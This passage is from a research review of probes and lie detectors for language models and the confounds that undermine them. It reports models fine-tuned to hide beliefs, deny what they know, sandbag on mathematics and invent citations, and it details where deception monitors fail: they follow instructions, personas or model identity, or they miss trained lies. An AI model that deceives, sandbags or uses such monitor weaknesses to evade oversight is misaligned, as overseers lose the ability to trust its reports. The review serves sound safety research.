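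Plausibility is only one possible reason for the large drop from 77% to under 60%. A model that gives the right answer half the time has no stable representation of the right answer for a probe to detect. The data also paired each label with the answer alone, and an answer of five or six tokens can be impossible to judge without its question. Orgad and colleagues' probes, which used the answer in the context of the question, did better on evenly split questions in three of four models.

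### Truth, common belief and ignorance

Text probability and simple association do not fully explain the best probes' results, but other properties are much harder to rule out. Levinstein and Herrmann list several, including "true and commonly believed", "true and easily verified online" and "accepted by the scientific community". A probe that tracked one of these would score as well on ordinary test sets as one that tracked truth. Marks and Tegmark acknowledge that they cannot distinguish truth from common belief because their statements are uncontroversial.

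This limit is partly unavoidable, because researchers can only label a statement if they know whether it is true, which favours facts that are easy to check and widely accepted. Popular misconceptions are an exception, because many people believe them even though the right answer is known. TruthfulQA contains such cases, but Namjoo and colleagues found that many of its labels can be guessed from the wording of the answers.

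On balance, the evidence suggests that the middle and later layers of capable models carry a signal close to truth. Probes trained on sums transfer to negated statements about cities, which is hard to explain otherwise. The tests of rewording and context show that the signal is fragile and that a carelessly trained probe can miss it, but they don't explain the transfer.

Nearly all of this evidence concerns facts that the models have learned well. Marks and Tegmark used large cities and common Spanish words, and the test with plausible falsehoods excluded facts the model seemed not to have learned. Many real errors occur when the model hasn't learned the relevant fact. For example, a model that names the wrong birthplace for an obscure writer may have no stored birthplace to compare with its answer, in which case even a perfect probe for what the model represents as true could not detect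 the error.

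## Do lie detectors respond to falsehood, or to instructions and roles?

When a model lies, its hidden states contain the correct answer, which its statement contradicts. A probe should therefore catch a lie more easily than a mistake about an obscure writer. But researchers usually get a model to lie by giving it an instruction or a role, and a detector can score well by recognising the instruction or role instead of the falsehood.

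An answer key can show that a model's answer is wrong, but the answer is a lie only if it also contradicts what the model represents as true. The usual check is to ask the same question under a neutral prompt, but this doesn't work if training changed the model's answers under every prompt. Cooney and colleagues give the example of a model trained to say that the sky is green. It is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. The training may instead have changed what it represents as true, or taught it to produce "green" as a reflex. Cooney and colleagues reviewed seven families of models that other researchers had trained to conceal things, and found limited evidence that the models held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

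### Training on instructions to deceive

Many lie detectors use a design that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues introduced in 2025. It uses two system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model reads before the user's message. One tells the model to pretend to be an honest person making statements about the world, and the other tells it to pretend to be a deceptive one. After each prompt, the researchers insert the same statement, such as one about the size of the blue whale, as if the model had written it. The probe learns to predict which prompt preceded the statement.

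The researchers leave out the last five tokens of each statement, so the text may stop at "The blue whale is the", before it becomes true or false. Both classes therefore contain identical words, so the probe can't use clues in the wording of the answers. But the labels record only the instruction, so the probe never learns from the difference between a true and a false statement.

An instruction to deceive gives the model a goal and a character to play, and it changes which answers are probable and which are obedient. When the model lies as instructed, all of these properties coincide with falsehood, but in role-play an answer can have some of them without the others. The next table shows how four hypothetical detectors, each measuring one property perfectly, would treat four answers.

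| Answer | Falsehood | Intent to deceive | A prompt that calls for falsehood | Departure from the role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Told to lie, the model says the Earth is flat | Flag | Flag | Flag | Pass |
| Playing a flat-earther, it says the Earth is flat | Flag | Pass | Flag | Pass |
| Playing a flat-earther, it says the Earth is round | Pass | Unclear | Flag | Flag |
| As an ordinary assistant, it says the Earth is round | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

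Comparing only the first and last rows cannot distinguish the first three detectors. The third row is the most useful because a true answer there goes against the role.

The source of the text can also be a confound. In *When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues tested detectors that use encodings of a model's written output to catch sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. The detectors had learned to recognise which model wrote the text, so they caught 89% of cases in a test that mixed text from different models, but only 2% when the honest and deceptive text came from the same model.

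### Do these probes detect intent?

In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) measured how much the wording of the instructions matters. They trained 2,000 probes on Gemma 2 9B with different pairs of prompts, sets of facts, layers and choices of tokens. The choice of prompt pair explained 70.6% of the variance in the probes' AUROC, while the choice of training facts explained only 2.5%. On Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 71.0% and 4.5%.

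Natarajan and colleagues conclude that the probes detect the intent to deceive rather than the content of a statement. The result shows that the subject of the training facts hardly matters. But the design makes this likely, because the honest and deceptive examples contain the same facts and differ only in their prompts. A probe that measured the role or the instruction would depend on the prompts just as much as one that measured intent. The percentages also depend on how much the prompts varied compared with the facts.

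Their tests of specific kinds of deception are more informative. They wrote pairs of prompts for 16 kinds, including bluffing, evasion and forgery, and trained a probe on each pair. They generated a test set for each kind, using different wording. The matching probe beat the general honest-or-deceptive probe on 12 of the 16 sets and ranked among the top three on eight, compared with about three expected by chance. The evasion probe scored 0.999 on evasion. A reply can evade a question without saying anything false, so falsehood alone probably doesn't explain that score. Either intent or the instruction could explain it, because the researchers produced the evasive replies by telling the model to evade.

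The general probe had an average AUROC of 0.689 on ten existing deception datasets. The best single alternative, chosen using separate data, reached 0.721. Picking the best specialised probe for each dataset gave 0.797, but this is an upper limit because the probes were picked after seeing the results.

The general probe's mistakes are more consistent with detecting roles than with detecting intent. It flagged many harmless pieces of fiction. In another case, the prompt told the model to act as a Boeing spokesperson and protect the company's reputation, even by leaving things out. The user asked whether Boeing had known about software problems before the 737 MAX crashes. The general probe flagged the truthful answer as deceptive, but a probe trained on prompts for overt lies did not. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the general probe may classify the truth as deceptive when the role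 calls for a lie.

### When two labels coincide

On one dataset of lies told under pressure, the general probe scored 0.374, worse than guessing. Such reversals are common. After a lie-detection contest, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, tested five linear probes and found that each was significantly reversed on at least one unfamiliar dataset. A reversed score can look like evidence that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

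Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, shows that the choice of training examples can produce the same result. In a simple game, the system prompt contains a secret number, 0 or 1, and someone asks the model for it. The model should tell an ally the true number and a rival the other one.

| Who asks | Secret number | Answer the game calls for |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
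| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

Suppose a researcher trains a truth probe only on the ally cases, where the model cooperates. The secret number and the required answer are the same in both ally rows, so the researcher cannot tell from the training data which of the two the probe has learned. If it has learned the required answer, it will misclassify every rival case. Statements about cities pose the same problem when none of them contains "not".

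Jayabahu used rewards to train Gemma-2-9B until it gave rivals a false answer about a secret number every time. At the final layer, a truth probe trained on ally cases had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival cases. A probe trained on both kinds of case scored 1.000 on the same hidden states, so they still contained information about the secret number.

The second probe was trained on about twice as many examples, including labelled rival cases, so the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came from separating the two labels. The prompt also stated the number, so the probe may have read a stored copy of it. None of the trained or instructed versions deceived reliably when the model had to work the number out. Jayabahu claims only that a reversed score is not enough to show that the truth is missing, and does not claim that coinciding labels caused the reversed scores in other studies.

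Testing a probe on more honest cases may not reveal the problem. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B several versions of the instruction to deceive rivals and tested two truth probes on one version. The first probe was built from ally cases under that version, and the second from ally cases under another version. Both classified every held-out ally case correctly, but on the same rival cases the first scored 0.080 and the second 0.986.

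### Personas that assert falsehoods

von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on role-play. They wrote system prompts for 15 personas who reject established facts, including a conspiracy theorist, a medieval physician and a party member from George Orwell's *1984*. Three models answered 1,486 questions twice each, once as an ordinary assistant and once in character, which gave 8,916 responses. An automated judge and then one of the researchers checked that the assistant's answer was true and the persona's was false. Each question has one true and one false answer from each model, so question difficulty cannot help a probe.

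In the second version of the data, both answers follow the persona's prompt, so the system prompt doesn't reveal the label. The flat-earther says that the Earth is flat in one answer and round in the other. This compares the second and third rows of the table of hypothetical detectors.

They also built three datasets in which the true answer lacks some property that usually accompanies truth:

- **Likelihood.** The model first reads a 16-round quiz in which wrong answers earn points and right ones do not. By the next question, it gives the wrong answer a higher probability.
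- **Persona belief.** The prompt describes a character, Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13, but leaves the model free to agree or disagree with her. The answers are 42 and 13.
- **Compliance.** The prompt requires an answer in square brackets. The right answer to 7 + 6 appears in round brackets, as (13), and a wrong answer appears in square ones, as [11].

The table gives AUROCs for Llama 3.3 70B and describes each probe by its training data. The first two rows are versions of the same probe, and the last is a new probe by von Klinski and colleagues.

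| Training data | Original prompts | Both answers under the persona | Likelihood | Persona belief | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True and false statements | 0.628 | 0.607 | 0.982 | 0.621 | 0.070 |
| The same statements in chat format | 0.899 | 0.885 | 1.000 | 0.791 | 0.105 |
| Instructions to be honest or untruthful | 0.921 | 0.824 | 0.588 | 1.000 | 0.069 |
| Instructions to be honest or dishonest | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
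| Characters with a reason to be honest or deceive | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Replies to "Did you lie?" | 0.901 | 0.328 | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.141 |
| Answers that repeat or contradict the prompt | 0.906 | 0.901 | 0.639 | 1.000 | 0.032 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you a helpful AI?" | 0.549 | 0.325 | 0.791 | 1.000 | 0.046 |
| "Yes" or "no" to "Are you being deceptive?" | 0.196 | 0.655 | 0.643 | 0.000 | 0.956 |
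| Statements, plus true answers that disobey the prompt | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

With the original prompts, most of the earlier probes score between 0.86 and 0.94. When both answers come after the persona's prompt, the probe trained on instructions to be honest or dishonest falls to 0.438. We would expect roughly this result if the probe mainly detected the prompt, because the prompt is now the same for both answers.

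The "Did you lie?" probe falls further, to 0.328, so it usually ranks the persona's falsehoods as more honest than the truth. With the same pairs of answers after the ordinary assistant prompt, it scored 0.991. Its ranking of the answers therefore depends heavily on the role. One possible reason is that the probe reads the model's reply to a follow-up question, which the model may answer in character. For example, a model playing a flat-earther might say it lied after stating that the Earth is round, because the character believes that statement is false.

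All but one of the earlier probes score below 0.5 on the compliance test, and the exception, which scores 0.956, is reversed on two of the other tests. The compliance test does not completely isolate obedience, because an answer in the wrong brackets is also improbable. But three versions of the earlier probes score at least 0.98 on the likelihood test and below 0.15 on compliance, so low probability is unlikely to explain their errors. The compliance results are the clearest evidence that many lie detectors partly measure whether a text does what the prompt asked.

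High scores on the likelihood test are less meaningful than low ones. The prompt states the correct answer to each quiz question before the model replies, so a probe could score well by detecting whether the reply matches the prompt.

### Separating truth from obedience

The new probe's training data includes yes/no questions with an instruction to give the wrong answer. For example, the prompt might tell the model to always answer "No" and then ask whether oxygen has the symbol O. The researchers label "Yes" as honest, although it disobeys the prompt, and "No" as a lie. The obedient answer is the false one in these examples, but the training data also includes ordinary statements, which keep the probe from relying on disobedience as a sign of honesty.

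Even without chemical symbols as an extra topic, adding such examples raised the compliance score from 0.105 to 1.000, and the score with both answers under the persona from 0.885 to 0.975. The perfect compliance score is unsurprising, because the researchers designed the training data with that confound in mind. The persona result is better evidence for a signal of falsehood, because the training data contained no personas and the true answers went against the role.

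The probe does worst on fictional worlds. For the persona of a wizard from the Harry Potter books, it scored 0.892 on Llama and 0.693 on Gemma 3 27B when both answers were given under the persona. Von Klinski and colleagues suggest that models may have learned facts about such worlds in close connection with facts about the real world.

A probe can pass all three confounder tests and still fail on personas. On Gemma 4 31B, the "Did you lie?" probe scored at least 0.990 on all three tests, but only 0.171 when both answers came after the persona's prompt. Some other confound must be involved, and the new probe could have similar weaknesses that nobody has tested for.

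### Does role-play change what a model represents as true?

In these results, a probe that follows the persona counts as failing. But Cooney and colleagues caution that role-play might change what the model represents as true. If it does, the probe would be measuring that representation correctly.

In *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026) looked for such a change using historical personas. They wrote false statements that a persona would have accepted, and false statements on the same topics that the persona would have rejected. For Darwin, one of the accepted statements was that the "luminiferous aether" carries light. A probe trained on Marks and Tegmark's statements scored both kinds on a scale where 0 is the average for false statements and 1 is the average for true ones.

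Sturgeon and colleagues also had the model assert a false claim and then challenged it ("Are you sure?"), and they asked other questions whose answers depended on the claim. The table shows results for Llama 3.3 70B after three kinds of training.

| Training | Rise in probe score | Defended the claim | Reasoned from the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers in character | +0.05 | 14% | 35% |
| Deeper character training | +0.12 | 62% | 70% |
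| Harmful advice | +0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Training the model on in-character answers made it sound like the persona but barely changed the probe's scores, and the model usually abandoned its claim when challenged. Prompting had a similarly small effect on the scores. These results suggest that ordinary role-play leaves the model's representation of truth mostly intact, as a falsehood detector requires.

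The results differ for deeper training. Character training first taught the model to prefer replies that fit a written description of the persona, then trained it on the persona's reflections about itself. The model trained on harmful advice became broadly misaligned, which is known as emergent misalignment. Its probe scores rose most (+0.28) for claims that denied or excused historical atrocities. The last row therefore covers different claims from the other two, so the sizes of the changes are only roughly comparable.

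Even a prompt had a small selective effect. For all 15 personas, it lowered the probe's scores less for falsehoods the persona would have accepted than for those the persona would have rejected. The study applied the probe to statements in the user's message, so it measured how the model represents claims it reads in character, not what happens while it asserts them.

### Do the answers depend on the truth direction?

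A probe's readings can follow a persona's answers even if the model does not use the probe's direction to produce them. In *Truth probes follow the persona, but the answer doesn't go through them*, Ghosh (2026) tested this by prompting models from four families to play a European scholar living in 1500. With the persona, the models labelled as true 41% to 89% of the falsehoods that people believed in 1500, compared with 3% to 6% without it. The truth probes' readings also shifted towards "true".

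Ghosh then removed the truth direction from the models' hidden states, which reduced the persona's effect on their answers by only 0% to 13%. If the persona had changed the answers mainly through that direction, removing it should have undone most of the change. A probe at the position where the model gives its answer tracked the answers closely (correlations of 0.82 to 0.94) but accounted for only 1% to 18% of the persona's effect.

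This is compatible with Marks and Tegmark's finding that shifting hidden states along a truth direction changes a model's judgements. The direction can influence an answer even if a persona mostly acts through something else, as Ghosh's experiment suggests. Ghosh is less confident about the mechanism than about the persona's effect on answers. The results cover only linear probes, and information about truth could survive in other directions after the removal.

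The role can also change how a model represents traits other than truth. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* reports that the direction for a trait such as assertiveness depends on the active persona, which affects how well probes work. A probe built from an assistant's ordinary replies may therefore work less well as the model moves away from the assistant role.

### Lies without an instruction in the prompt

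The most worrying lies would come from a model that had learned in training to conceal something and did so without being prompted to. Cooney and colleagues compared these lies with prompted ones.

For the prompted lies, the study used 64 system prompts that encouraged lying and 64 that encouraged honesty. It tested four detectors on 31 open models with between 2 billion and 1 trillion parameters. All four worked better on more capable models, with rank correlations from 0.41 to 0.71.

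They then trained 13 models to hide something, using two 27-billion-parameter versions of Qwen. Some models assumed the user was a woman, and some assumed the user was a man, but they denied knowing the user's gender. Others deliberately did badly on mathematics questions in English, or invented citations about AI safety. The researchers first used a system prompt to produce each behaviour, then fine-tuned the models on the resulting replies with the prompt removed.

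These models write out their reasoning before they answer. Cooney and colleagues kept only replies in which the reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. They also looked for the belief in indirect tasks, such as translating "I went to the bakery" into French, where the verb ending can depend on the speaker's gender. The gender models acted on the belief in 60% of such cases with one version of Qwen and 78% with the other. On 94% of new questions, the mathematics models reasoned about underperforming.

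The next table gives median balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of lies a detector flags and the share of honest answers it passes. Guessing gives 0.5. The last detector uses the probabilities the model assigns to "yes" and "no" on 50 unrelated questions that follow its answer.

| Detector | Prompted lies | Trained lies | AUROC, prompted | AUROC, trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe trained on honest and deceptive instructions | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
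| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

Balanced accuracy exaggerates the loss of information. Cooney and colleagues set each detector's cutoff to flag 1% of ordinary replies, which worked badly for the trained lies, but both probes still ranked a lie above an honest answer about three times in four. An earlier result also depended on the cutoff. The probe trained on instructions had a reported detection rate of at least 96% with 1% false alarms, but the rate fell to 73.2% when Cooney and colleagues corrected a discrepancy in the code that set its cutoff.

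The fourth detector was another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which read the reasoning and the answer and judged whether the model had lied. Its balanced accuracy on the trained lies was 0.82. This score partly reflects how the researchers selected the replies. They kept only those whose reasoning revealed the model's belief, and GPT-5.5 Pro read that same reasoning.

This limitation is hard to avoid. Researchers need some way of detecting a lie to show that a model holds a belief it denies, so they can only test detectors on lies they can already identify by other means.

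Cooney and colleagues investigated why the other detectors did worse by giving the original system prompts about the user's gender to models without the special training. The probe trained on instructions and the unrelated-questions detector still had balanced accuracy close to chance, so they apparently could not detect this kind of lie even with an instruction in the prompt. The "Did you lie?" probe had a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so its drop on the trained models probably comes from the fine-tuning. The probe may partly detect an instruction to lie, which the trained models no longer have in their prompts, but fine-tuning may also have changed how the models represent the lie. The researchers trained new detectors for each model, so the drop does not come simply from applying an old probe to a changed model.

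### From one kind of lie to another

More training on lies does not necessarily produce a general detector. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 labelled examples from 12 settings, including pressure to hide a fact, role-play, flattery and sandbagging. They fine-tuned whole Gemma 3 models, not just probes, so that the models could judge whether they themselves had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie included in training, but was only about 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds.

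Detection transferred best between similar settings. Training a detector on cases where a model denied having an ability helped it detect deliberately bad chess, but training on factual lies did not help with role-play. Hopkins and colleagues suggest that a company spokesperson's persona may change what the model represents as true. A detector trained on such "lies" would then learn to recognise a change of context. They also suggest that some of the lies were reflexive, with no intent to deceive.

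The researchers did not test either explanation directly, and their labels were uncertain. When GPT-5 reviewed the first set of labels with full information about each case, about a quarter of them changed. The researchers used the revised labels in their main experiments, but they found even their best labels hard to trust.
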